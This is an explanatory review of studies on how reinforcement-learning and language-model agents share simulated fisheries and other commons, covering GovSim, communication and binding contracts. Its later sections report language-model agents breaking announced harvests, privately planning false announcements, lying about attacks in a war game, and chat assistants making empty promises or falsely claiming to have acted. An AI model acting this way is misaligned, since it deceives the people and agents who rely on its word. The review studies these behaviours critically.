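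In their fishery, S is the level at which an unfished stock settles. When the stock is s, each unit of effort catches s/(2S) units of fish, so fishing is easier when fish are plentiful. A stock of x left in the water becomes x·e^(1 − x/S) by the next time step. Each agent can exert between 0 and 1 units of effort. In one of the tests with four agents, S was about 1.6. If all four fished an unfished stock at full effort, they would empty the lake at once, because their combined effort is enough to catch 2 units.

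In that test, agents without the signal all fished at every time step, at about 40% of full effort on average. With the signal, agents 1 and 3 learned to fish when it was 1 or 3, and agents 2 and 4 when it was 2 or 4. When two agents had a signal with three values, they took turns on the first two and let the fish recover on the third. Nobody programmed these conventions. They resemble the fixed rotas that irrigators use, except that the agents never discussed them.

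Across the conditions that Danassis and colleagues tested, the signal raised the agents' total reward by 258% on average and by 3,306% at most. It also widened, by 46% on average, the range of conditions in which they could avoid depletion. The largest percentage gains can be misleading, because the reward without a signal is very small when a group quickly destroys its fish. When fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10%. The length of the signal's cycle didn't need to match the number of agents. For 32 agents, cycles of 16 to 48 values raised total reward by 255% to 474%.

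To check whether agents used the signal, the researchers adapted Lowe and colleagues' causal measure. The agents' behaviour depended most on the signal when fish were scarce but a sustainable strategy was still achievable. With a different learning algorithm, however, the agents never found a sustainable strategy, with or without the signal.

A common signal avoids the trap that selfish senders fall into because no agent chooses it, so none can gain by sending a false one. It repeats reliably from the first day of training, so agents can learn to rely on it even though it has no meaning at first. Agents are still tempted to overfish, since one that also fishes on the others' turns catches more that day. The signal doesn't show how many fish are left, and agents cannot use it to propose a new plan or complain about a cheat.

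### Suggesting what others should do

Jin, Wei and Montana (2025), in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, let agents send messages closer to proposals. Each agent learns its own policy and, for every other agent, a policy it would like that agent to follow. In a commons, this usually means asking the others to use less of the resource. Agents then share their suggestions and the probabilities with which they choose their own moves.

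The training program improves each agent's own reward as if the others were following its suggestions, but adds two penalties. One applies when the agent's behavior moves further from what the others suggested, and the other when its suggestions move further from what the others do. Both depend on the squared differences between the probabilities, summed over the possible moves. If the others suggest that an agent always choose the first of two moves and it does so only 40% of the time, the sum is 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.72.

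The researchers tested the method in smaller versions of Harvest and Cleanup and in two other games. In one of these, agents decide whether to help chase prey. With two agents, each loses 1 point if both join in and 3 if neither does. If only one does, it loses 4 and the other loses nothing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. After training, both agents almost always joined the chase, and each almost always suggested that the other should. Across all four games, the method did about as well as methods in which agents share much more about their rewards or policies, though a method that gave agents extra rewards for cooperating did best in one game. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the penalties, so suggestions alone did not explain the cooperation.

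This result doesn't show that selfish agents will follow suggestions, since the penalties give them a reason to do so that the game itself does not. Jin, Wei and Montana designed the method to raise the group's total reward, but a higher total can leave some agents with little. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents on a combination of their own and the group's rewards, the groups earned more but shared it very unequally. In Cleanup, every group that scored more than 20 points had at least one agent that earned zero or less.

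Jin, Wei and Montana also assume that agents make honest suggestions, but note that real agents may be selfish or deceptive. The method takes much more computation as groups grow, because each agent needs a policy network for itself and one for every other agent. Five agents need 25 networks, and a hundred need 10,000. The researchers suggest giving each agent a single network with several outputs, and using reputation systems or other incentives to encourage honest suggestions.

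## Does talk help language-model agents keep a resource alive?

Agents built on large language models can already interpret "let's each take ten", so unlike reinforcement learners they can propose, argue about and accept a quota from the start. Since 2024, researchers have put such agents in charge of simulated fisheries and other shared resources. Agents that can talk seem to overuse a resource less, but there is much less evidence for this than there is for people. Talking may often help by supplying a calculation that the agents failed to do on their own.

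### The GovSim fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running the same language model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month goes as follows:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once.
2. The program announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss whatever they like.
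3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes.

Each run lasts 12 months unless the lake's stock falls below 5 tonnes, which counts as collapse and ends the run early. The agents' messages are not binding, but unlike in the token game, the others can identify an agent that cheats. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging the agents to cooperate or be greedy.

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold in month t as

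f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the stock, x is the group's total catch and g is the growth multiplier, which is 2 here. When the lake is full, the condition is 2(100 − x) ≥ 100, so the group can take at most 50 tonnes, or 10 each. Because the fish double, the threshold is always half the stock. Ten tonnes each is therefore safe only while the lake is full.

An agent can still gain by taking more. Suppose four agents take 10 tonnes each and the fifth takes 20. The 40 tonnes left regrow to 80, so the group must cut its next catch from 50 tonnes to 30 to refill the lake. If all five share that cut equally, each gives up 4 tonnes. The fifth agent ends up 6 tonnes ahead, the other four each end up 4 tonnes behind, and the group loses 10 tonnes overall.

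GovSim also includes versions of the same dilemma in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river. The arithmetic is identical, but agents did better in the fishing version. Piatti and colleagues suggest that this is because agents in the other versions have to keep track of two things, such as sheep and grass.

### What the first models did

Piatti and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2024, with five runs in each of the three scenarios. The table shows the five models that kept a resource going for the full 12 months in at least one run. Efficiency is the group's catch as a share of what it could have taken by fishing at the threshold of a full lake every month.

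| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 26% |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 17% to 20% |

The best model succeeded in 8 runs out of 15, and most models exhausted the resource almost immediately. The weaker models hardly had a chance to talk, so their failures don't show whether talking would have helped them. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, point out that the agents cannot communicate until they have harvested once. If five agents each take 20 tonnes in the first month, the lake is empty before any of them can talk.

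### Taking the conversation away

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of discussion by rerunning the simulation without it. They report that agents without communication overused the resource by 22%, though they give the figure as 21% in their introduction.

Overuse here is the share of individual harvests that were too large. The published formula compares one agent's catch with the whole group's threshold, but the results make sense only if each catch is compared with an equal share of that threshold, since groups whose members take 20 tonnes each score 100%. The 22% increase without communication is also ambiguous. With communication, the models in this test overharvested in about 24% of their choices. Without it, the rate would be about 46% if the increase is 22 percentage points, but only about 29% if it is 22% of the original rate.

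Overuse is also a poor predictor of survival. If one agent takes 11 tonnes every month and the others take 9, a fifth of all harvests are too large, yet the fish stock never shrinks. If a group fishes sustainably for five months and then one agent takes 60 tonnes, only about 3% of the group's harvests are too large, but the stock collapses.

Piatti and colleagues ran this comparison only on the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, so the result applies to models that could often manage a resource for several months. A model that barely gets through the first harvest might gain much more from talking, or might be unable to use the messages it receives.

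### What the agents said

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' remarks into information, negotiation and relational talk, which covers excuses and punishment. One of the researchers checked 100 remarks and agreed with 72% of the more detailed labels. Averaged over the stronger models, 54% of remarks were negotiation, 45% were information and 1% were relational, but the paper's introduction gives 62% for negotiation.

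In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainability threshold. GPT-4-turbo sometimes argued for catching less than the lake could sustain. When an agent had caught too much, the others showed concern, but that agent usually avoided the subject instead of asking for a larger share.

The agents had an easier task than most human negotiators. Borah (2026) notes in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that every GovSim agent has the same role and right to harvest. Fifty tonnes also divide evenly among five, so the fair plan is also the best plan.

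Piatti and colleagues made the task harder by adding a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable pattern before a fifth joined them. The newcomer knew nothing of the earlier months and was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs out of 15, which chance could easily produce. But the average catch per agent also fell by nearly half, from 66 units to 35.

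In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and cut back after the others talked to it. The group may have enforced its norm with words alone, or the newcomer may have learned how quickly its catches would ruin the lake. Even an agent that cares only about profit has a reason to keep the lake alive if it expects to go on fishing.

### Strong agents and weak ones

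Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model, and the same models succeeded and failed as before. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months in every run. The GPT-4o agents caught about 71 tonnes each over the year when they could have caught 120, although they could have raised this in their monthly discussions.

When all five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, they emptied the lake in the first month. Curvo and colleagues then mixed GPT-4o-mini with stronger models to see whether those models could teach it.

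| Group | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Average catch per agent (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 in 3 | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 | 32.3 |

When most of the group ran on stronger models, the GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month, then cut back once the others had proposed a limit. This change came too late if too many agents had already overfished. Curvo and colleagues conclude that language models can influence one another's decisions by talking.

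A sample conversation from these runs shows how an agreement can fail even if everyone keeps it. A GPT-4o-mini agent has just caught 20 tonnes. A DeepSeek-V3 agent proposes a sustainable limit of 10 tonnes each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent accepts on condition that the rest do the same. If the other four agents caught 10 tonnes each that month, the lake regrows to only 80 tonnes, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tonnes each. If all five then take 10 each, they leave 30 tonnes, which regrow to 60. The next month's catch leaves 10 tonnes, which regrow to 20, too few to fill the quota in the fourth month.

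Something like this probably happened to the groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents. They lasted 3.7 months on average, and each agent caught an average of 32 tonnes, the same as if the group had caught 60 tonnes in one month and 50 in each of two others. About 69% of their harvests were too large. The GPT-4o-mini agent made only a fifth of the harvests, so the GPT-4-turbo agents must have overfished too. The groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents averaged 8 tonnes per agent each month, so they must have lowered their limit below 10 at some point.

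### Newer models that can talk

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of GovSim. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and can save any surplus. An agent whose catch and savings total less than 7 must leave permanently. Rehm mainly studied what happens when agents write their own laws, but the comparison groups could only talk. Each row of the table covers 40 runs.

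| Size of the lake | Largest sustainable catch | What five agents need | Lake lasted 12 rounds | Lake lasted and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 20% | 5% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 35 | 20% | 0% |

When the lake stayed at 100, it could supply over 40% more than the agents needed, yet talking groups destroyed it in more than a quarter of the runs. The lake that shrank to 65 could also have fed everyone if the agents had saved some of the early surplus, but they almost never saved enough. In the last version, harvesting could not keep all five agents alive, so someone had to leave or starve. Rehm had no silent groups for comparison, so we can see how often groups failed despite talking, but not how much talking helped.

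Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elected leaders to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. At the start of each cycle, four candidates each write a plan for the resource, and the other agents elect one of them. Everyone then harvests in private. Afterwards, only the leader sees the true figures. The leader then reports on them, truthfully or not, and opens the discussion. Regrowth is random, with a multiplier between 1 and 3, so 50 tonnes left in the water may become anything from 50 tonnes to the 100-tonne cap by the next cycle.

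Elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6% across several strong models. The agents most often elected candidates instructed to value the group's reward. Rehm observes that the vote authorises no binding action, because each agent still chooses its own catch. A leader's plan is therefore also cheap talk, and the gains come from organising the talk better.

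Part of the gain may also come from the timing of the discussion. In Faulkner and colleagues' study, voters hear a plan before they first fish, whereas agents in the original GovSim fish first and talk afterwards. Since so many of the early groups failed in the first month, holding the discussion earlier might by itself achieve much of what a leader does.

### Agents that cannot talk

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests how recent models share a resource when they can't send each other messages or see how much each has taken. Four agents each manage an electricity supply that has a surplus by day and runs short at night. Together they need to draw 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a shared reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full. They are told to keep their own supply going and warned that heavy use can reduce the reserve's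 future capacity. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refills, and ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 ten times each at every speed.

When the reserve's maximum refill was at least 11 kWh a round, all three models preserved it. They could meet their needs without restraint, and unlike the fishing agents, they were not allowed to draw more than they needed. When the maximum was 10 kWh, they ran the reserve down. At 9.17 kWh, 29 of the 30 groups emptied it, typically between rounds 14 and 20 out of 24. Nearly all the shortages then came in the second half of the run and affected the same agents that had caused them.

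Ignoring wear on the reserve, the agents could have kept it level if each had switched off a quarter of the gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh. That is less than half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 each uses in a night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that a planner acting for all four agents would keep the reserve going under the same rules.

Surprisingly, the reserve also survived in a calculation where each agent looked after only itself, as long as it valued each round about 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, selfish agents drained the reserve much as the language models did. The models were therefore behaving like impatient users, although the researchers note that poor planning or a partial understanding of the rules could look the same. If impatience or poor planning was the problem, a single message about the coming shortage might have helped even if the agents didn't trust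 each other. The study did not test this because its groups could not talk.

Raising the models' reasoning effort was not a reliable substitute for talk. Gemini's average shortfall below the best reserve level dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did no better than before.

Silent agents have a stronger incentive to overharvest in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of up to 256 agents by having three models write strategies in words and then turn them into short programs. In every round, each program chose between restrained and intensive harvesting, given only the number of others that had held back in the previous round. The models wrote half of the strategies under instructions to be selfish and the other half under instructions to serve the group.

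In this game, an agent that harvests intensively takes twice as much as one that holds back. If everyone else holds back, a single intensive harvester shrinks the next round's stock by 16% in a group of 4, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 people who tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone earning more. With groups of 4, just over half ended up with group-minded agents, and earnings were 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. With groups of 64, only 19% ended up with group-minded agents, and earnings were 15% of the way.

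Silent groups made up entirely of group-minded GPT or Claude strategies did well at every size, but the equivalent Gemini groups reached only about 50% with 64 members. Willis and colleagues suggest communication channels as one remedy to try. GovSim's discussions involve five agents, so they offer little guidance on whether a conversation among 64 would work.

### Restraint or arithmetic?

Talk could help a group of agents in two ways. It could persuade an agent to leave fish that it wanted to catch, perhaps by assuring it that the others will do the same, much as promises do among people. It could also tell an agent that doesn't want to ruin the lake how many fish are too many to catch, which a calculator could also do.

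Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory with the sustainable amount and a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It lengthened survival by four months on average and raised the average catch by 29 units per agent.

In Curvo and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month. When given the same sentence, they each took exactly 10 tonnes every month for the whole year. They did so from the first harvest, before anyone had spoken, so neither persuasion nor promises can explain the change. GPT-4o, which had been too cautious, raised its yearly catch from 71 tonnes to 116. The sentence did not help two versions of Llama-2, an older and weaker model. Because it mentions everyone's behaviour as well as giving a number, it might also remind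 agents of a moral rule. But GPT-4o-mini followed that rule to the tonne as soon as it had the right figure, which suggests that it had lacked the figure.

Models that were better at choosing a sustainable catch without a group to talk to also survived longer in GovSim. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 such problems, and differences in the scores accounted for 92% of the differences in survival time. Even the best model chose sustainably only 30% of the time, which they take as a sign that the agents needed conversation to reach a sustainable norm. That is reasonable, but the correlation also means that the models that did well after talking were the ones that needed the least help. The 92% is a rough figure, because eight of the 13 models in the main results survived less than two months, so the fit depends heavily on the other five. The test may also partly measure general ability,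 since stronger models are better at most things.

Reasoning can help agents keep a resource alive even when they don't exchange messages. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five silent agents, all using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In one condition, each agent had to work out whether the resource was contested and whether the agents should divide it, and then take the share that went with its label. Average survival rose from 26.5% to 85.2%, which appears to mean that groups lasted about ten of the 12 rounds instead of about three. Without the step of working out whether the resource was contested, survival fell to 58.1%, because agents divided up the whole stock instead of the part they could safely harvest.

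Yuan and colleagues also instructed some agents to predict what the others would do and respond to it. One such method did worse, at 16.4%, than giving the agents no special instructions. The researchers think this is because an agent that expects the others to harvest heavily tries to harvest first. Arithmetic does not solve this problem, but assurances from the others might, if the agent believed them.

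Curvo and colleagues' most puzzling result also suggests that agents respond to more than the numbers in a game. They rewrote the fishery as a shared house where rubbish piles up and housemates must sacrifice something to remove it, and designed the two games to be mathematically equivalent. Only three of 12 models had kept the lake alive in every run, but eight of 11 kept the house liveable. In the house, the agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. They may have learned from human writing that people share chores, and had no equally familiar rule for sharing a lake.

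Talk among these agents therefore seems to help most when they are already willing to hold back and only need to agree on a number. The task was harder in Rehm's shrinking lakes, where agents had to save for lean months or accept that one of them would go without, and groups that talked nearly always failed. None of these studies gives agents the right number and then varies whether they can talk, so we can only guess how much talk helps beyond working out that number. Agreeing on a number also protects the lake only if the agents then keep to it.

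## Do agents harvest what they said they would?

People mostly keep their harvest agreements. Players in Ostrom's token games broke theirs on only 5% to 13% of occasions. In experiments published in 2026, language-model agents went back on their announcements far more often, in some games nearly every time. How worrying that is depends on who wrote the announcement, what the agents were instructed to aim for and what the researchers counted as a breach.

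### How to measure the gap

A positive say-do gap means that an agent took more than it announced. To measure the gap, researchers first have to identify the announcement. Some experiments ask each agent for a number. In free discussion, a researcher or another language model has to decide whether "let's each take 10" is a promise or only a proposal, and whether "I'll hold back if you all do" still applies after somebody has overfished. Pavitt found that people usually accept a plan by repeating or clarifying it, so a search for the words "I agree" would miss many pledges.

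In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a detector for promises that chat assistants make. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its flags, but it found only 69% of the replies in which they saw a promise. A commons study that relied on such a tool could undercount breaches, because it would miss any broken pledge that the detector overlooked.

The second step is to compare pledges with harvests. Suppose five agents each pledge 10 tonnes and then take 20, 11, 10, 10 and 4 from a lake that holds 100.

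| Measure | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | +1 tonne | The agent that took 4 offsets most of the excess of the one that took 20 |
| Harvests that differ from the pledge | 3 of 5 | Includes the agent that took 4 and left more for the others |
| Harvests above the pledge | 2 of 5 | Treats 1 extra tonne the same as 10 |
| Harvests above the pledge that earned the agent more that month | 2 of 5 | Would omit an agent that tried to cheat and lost by it |

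None of these measures accounts for information that agents receive after they pledge. If agents pledge 10 tonnes each because they expect a full lake, but it regrows to only 80 tonnes, the sustainable catch falls to 8 tonnes each. An agent that lowers its catch to 8 then has a gap of −2, although it did the right thing, while one that still takes 10 has no gap but shrinks the lake. Researchers can reduce the problem by letting agents revise their pledges once they know the stock, and by comparing each harvest with the latest pledge. They also need to report whether the pledge was sustainable, because five agents that each promise and take 20 tonnes have no gap but empty a full lake.

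Mistakes are harder to deal with. An agent that misjudges the threshold may take too much without meaning to cheat. Counting only profitable breaches excludes many of these mistakes, since they often lose the agent money, but it still includes those that happen to be profitable. It also requires an assumption about the other agents, because a breach may be profitable only if they keep their pledges.

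The rules of the simulation can also hide a breach. In the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), each agent requests a harvest but may receive less when fish are short. An agent that promised to take 20, requested 60 and received 20 would appear to have kept its promise. Researchers should therefore compare the promise with the request.

### Promises that the experimenters wrote

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with groups of three to five players. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They asked five times and recorded the most common answer. Averaged over models, games and group sizes, that answer differed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-30B (29.4%) and highest for Gemini 3 Flash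 (68.2%).

One of the games is a small commons. Each player catches between 0 and 5 fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player. With five players, the limit is 15.

If all five players announce 3, the total is exactly 15. A player who takes 4 instead raises it to 16, the lake collapses, and everyone gets nothing. This promise is therefore self-committing. If all five announce 2, the total is only 10, so one player can take 5, raising it to 13, and earn 5 instead of 2 while the others still get 2 each.

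Shi and colleagues sort breaches into four classes by how they change the agent's payoff and the group's welfare, assuming the others do what they announced. In the fishing game, the group's welfare means whether the lake survives.

| Class | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Example with five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | All announce 2 fish, and one takes 5 |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | All announce that they will give 5 tokens to a common fund, and one gives none |
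| Altruistic | No higher | Better | The others announce 15 fish in total and one player announces 2, but that player takes none |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | All announce 3 fish, and one takes 4 |

The selfish example comes from the public-goods game because a selfish breach is impossible in the fishing game. A player can gain only if the lake survives, and then the group is no worse off by this definition. The paper lists a few selfish breaches in four-player fishing, but these are impossible under its published rules. In the public-goods game, the experimenters multiply the fund by 1.5 and split it equally. If everyone gives 5 tokens, each player ends up with 7.5. If one player gives nothing, they end up with 11 and the others with 6.

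Models made a win-win breach in 72.9% of the scenarios that allowed one. The rate was 38.4% for selfish breaches, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. Shi and colleagues found sabotaging breaches concentrated in the fishing game, where models overshot the limit, and in a game about a crowded bar. They attribute these breaches to apparent errors in reasoning about the thresholds.

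"Win-win" is a generous label for taking 5 fish when everyone has announced 2, because if two of the five players do it, the total is 16 and nobody gets anything. In five-player fishing, the models departed from their announcements more than two-thirds of the time on average, so a model that expected similar models to do what they announced would often be wrong.

### What the 56.6% measures

The experimenters assigned the announcements and used every possible combination. Of the 252 combinations that five fishers can announce, 69 would empty the lake if everybody kept their word, so in those cases somebody has to break a promise to save it.

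Assigning the announcements also makes it possible to calculate the breach rate of a model that ignores them and simply chooses the move with the highest payoff. If the experimenters assigned every option equally often, such a model would break its announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options. Its average would be 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's. A high breach rate may therefore mean only that a model disregards an announcement someone else chose for it, not that it set out to deceive.

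Shi and colleagues chose this design so that every model would face the same temptations. They expect a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it made itself. But Vanberg's human players kept their own promises more often than promises other people had made.

Each game also lasted a single round, so nobody could retaliate or lose a good reputation. The prompts told the models to maximise their final payout, which in the public-goods game means giving nothing, whatever they have announced. The experiment shows that most models put this instruction ahead of an assigned promise, but not how often they would cheat without it, as in the GovSim fishery.

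The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 to read the models' explanations for 20,428 breaches and score how aware the models seemed of breaking a promise. The paper reports that most breaches came without such awareness, but its counts support a slightly weaker claim. In 49.6% of the breaches, the explanation never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any change. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its breaches, as one would expect of a model that ignored it, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3-235B.

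In one typical case, GPT-5-nano announced it would take 1 fish but took 5, and its only stated reason was that the lake would not collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced 0 and also took 5, noting that the rules contained "no enforcement mechanism for announcements". The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered its promise without mentioning it.

Another example shows how hard it is to tell a breach from an error. Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch 0 fish, and its explanation gave reasons for keeping that promise, yet the researchers recorded a catch of 5. The recorded catch is the most common of five answers, so the explanation may come from an answer that gave a different catch.

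### Promises that the agents wrote

A follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed two of these limitations. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds and wrote their own announcements. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intentions one after another, and each chose its action in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings were included in the next round's prompt. The prompts still told the agents to maximise their payout.

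The table shows results from the fishing game when all five agents ran on the same model, with 20 runs per model. The lake resets every round, so if it collapses, the agents lose only that round's catch. If all five catch the same amount, each can get at most 3 fish.

| Model | Breach rate, first round | Breach rate, last round | Breach rate, all rounds | Breaches that followed a planned false announcement | Average catch per agent |
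|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 71% | 74% | 54% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 41% | 54% | 89% | 1.15 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 10% | 28% | 2.05 |

Agents that chose their own words and could build a reputation still often broke their promises, so the earlier result cannot be entirely due to announcements being assigned. The Llama agents mostly did as they said and caught nearly twice as much as the others, although they left about a third of the safe catch in the lake. The Claude groups caught nothing in the first round, then broke fewer promises and caught more.

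In most of its breaches, Claude had already planned privately to announce one catch and take another. Shi and colleagues call these breaches premeditated, but caution that the plan is text the model generated and may not reflect what determined its choice. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's breaches did not follow such a plan, and some of these may have been reasonable responses to new information. For example, an agent that announces a catch of 3 and then hears the other four announce 4 each has a reason to change its mind, because the total would be 19.

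In mixed groups, honest agents can lose out to agents that break their announcements. When one Claude agent joined four Llama agents and announced first, it broke 77% of its announcements and caught 3.58 fish a round, while the Llama agents averaged 2.08. The Llama agents caught no less than they did when fishing among themselves, because the Claude agent mostly took fish they had left unused. This resembles the case in which everyone announces 2 and one player takes 5. With two Claude agents and three Llama agents, Claude's average fell to 2.80 and Llama's to 1.79, as one would expect if two large catches sometimes pushed the total past 15.

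A breach rate alone is a poor measure of cooperation, as another of the six games shows. Five diners split a bill, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone earns $3 if all order the cheap meal and $2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner earns more by ordering the expensive one, whatever the others do. The Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements in this game and earned $2.99 on average, because they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one.

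When Claude and GPT agents played together in the same game, both ordered the expensive meal in every round. At first they announced the cheap one, so about 90% of their announcements were false. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive meal. Their breach rate had fallen to zero and their trust in one another had risen from about 1.3 to 4, but they still earned $2 each. A falling breach rate in a commons could likewise mean that agents have learned to announce large harvests honestly, so researchers need to report the harvests alongside it.

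### Threats, diversions and broken promises of peace

False declarations also appear in a game where agents compete as well as share. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 GPT-5-mini agents that built up industry and armies. Both could wear down a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. In some conditions, each agent could declare which neighbour, if any, it would attack in the next turn.

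Agents' declarations were false 44% of the time when the prompt didn't say they could lie, and 65% of the time when it did. Bhandary and colleagues distinguish bluffs, where an agent threatens an attack and doesn't carry it out; diversions, where it names one target and attacks another; and backstabs, where it declares peace and attacks. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations, while backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

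The declarations concern attacks, not harvests, but a backstab is the closest match to promising restraint and then overharvesting. Backstabs were rare, which is encouraging, but the percentages are shares of all declarations, including threats. If agents seldom declared peace, the share of peace promises they broke could be larger than the backstab percentage. Some of the other "lies" may be changes of plan, since agents declared their attacks a turn in advance and a target could arm itself in the meantime.

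The shared resource survived better when agents could make declarations, even though the declarations were unreliable. Only 7% of those runs ended in extinction, compared with 40% of runs without declarations. However, the number of attacks rose slightly, and the share of agents alive at the end fell from 65% to 35%. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the declarations reorganised the fighting without reducing it. These results come from a single model, so other models might lie more or less. The model's instructions also falsely claimed that the agents could help the biosphere regrow.

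### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

An agent can also break its word because it was never able to keep it. Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or setup could carry it out after it finishes its reply. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" makes one if it runs only when the user writes to it. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

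- The agent lacks the ability, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- The agent will not be running at the promised time.
- The promise depends on somebody else, such as a colleague who will call back, whom the agent cannot instruct.

Tang and colleagues gave chat assistants 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. With no tools and no information about their setup, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most failures were empty commitments, and the rest were false claims to have already acted. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, and it usually said it could not do what the user asked. It also judged the replies, including its own.

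Telling the smaller models what their setup allowed cut their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a tool for scheduling reminders, because knowing about the tool did not make them use it. Having the models rewrite the replies that the detector flagged worked better in both cases. Rewriting made the replies more honest but did not schedule any reminders.

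The same failures could occur in a simulated commons. An agent with no memory from one month to the next can say "I'll take less next month to make up for this", but it won't remember saying so. An agent that promises "none of us will take more than 8" has no control over the other four. The harvest might not match either promise, but counting the mismatch as cheating would blame the agent for a limit of its setup. Before the first harvest, researchers can list what each agent can remember, see and control, and then set aside any pledge that requires more.

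## What changes when agents can make their agreements binding?

In the experiments on broken announcements, an agent could promise to take 10 tonnes of fish, take 20, and keep the extra. An agreement becomes binding when breaking it is unprofitable or impossible. Ostrom's volunteers could make their agreements partly binding by setting their own fines, but someone had to pay to impose each one. Artificial agents can bind themselves at lower cost because the program that runs the resource can also collect the fines.

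### A payment that removes the temptation

Suppose only two players share the resource in the token game. The best total is still 36 tokens, or 18 each, and the Nash equilibrium is 24 each. To keep the example small, each player can choose only 18 or 24. The table gives their earnings in cents beyond the private return.

| A puts in | B puts in | Without a contract: A, B | With a contract: A, B |
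|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 162, 162 | 162, 162 |
| 24 | 18 | 180, 135 | 153, 162 |
| 18 | 24 | 135, 180 | 162, 153 |
| 24 | 24 | 144, 144 | 144, 144 |

Without a contract, each player earns more by putting in 24, whatever the other does. Two selfish players therefore end up with 144 cents each, even if they promise to put in 18.

Now suppose the players can sign a contract under which anyone who puts in 24 tokens pays the other player 27 cents. That is 4.5 cents for each of the six extra tokens, which equals the loss each one causes a player who has put in 18. If both put in 24, the payments cancel. A player who puts in 18 earns 162 cents whatever the other does, and one who puts in 24 earns at most 153. Both players therefore do best to put in 18, and both gain by signing, because each earns 162 cents instead of the 144 they would earn without the contract.

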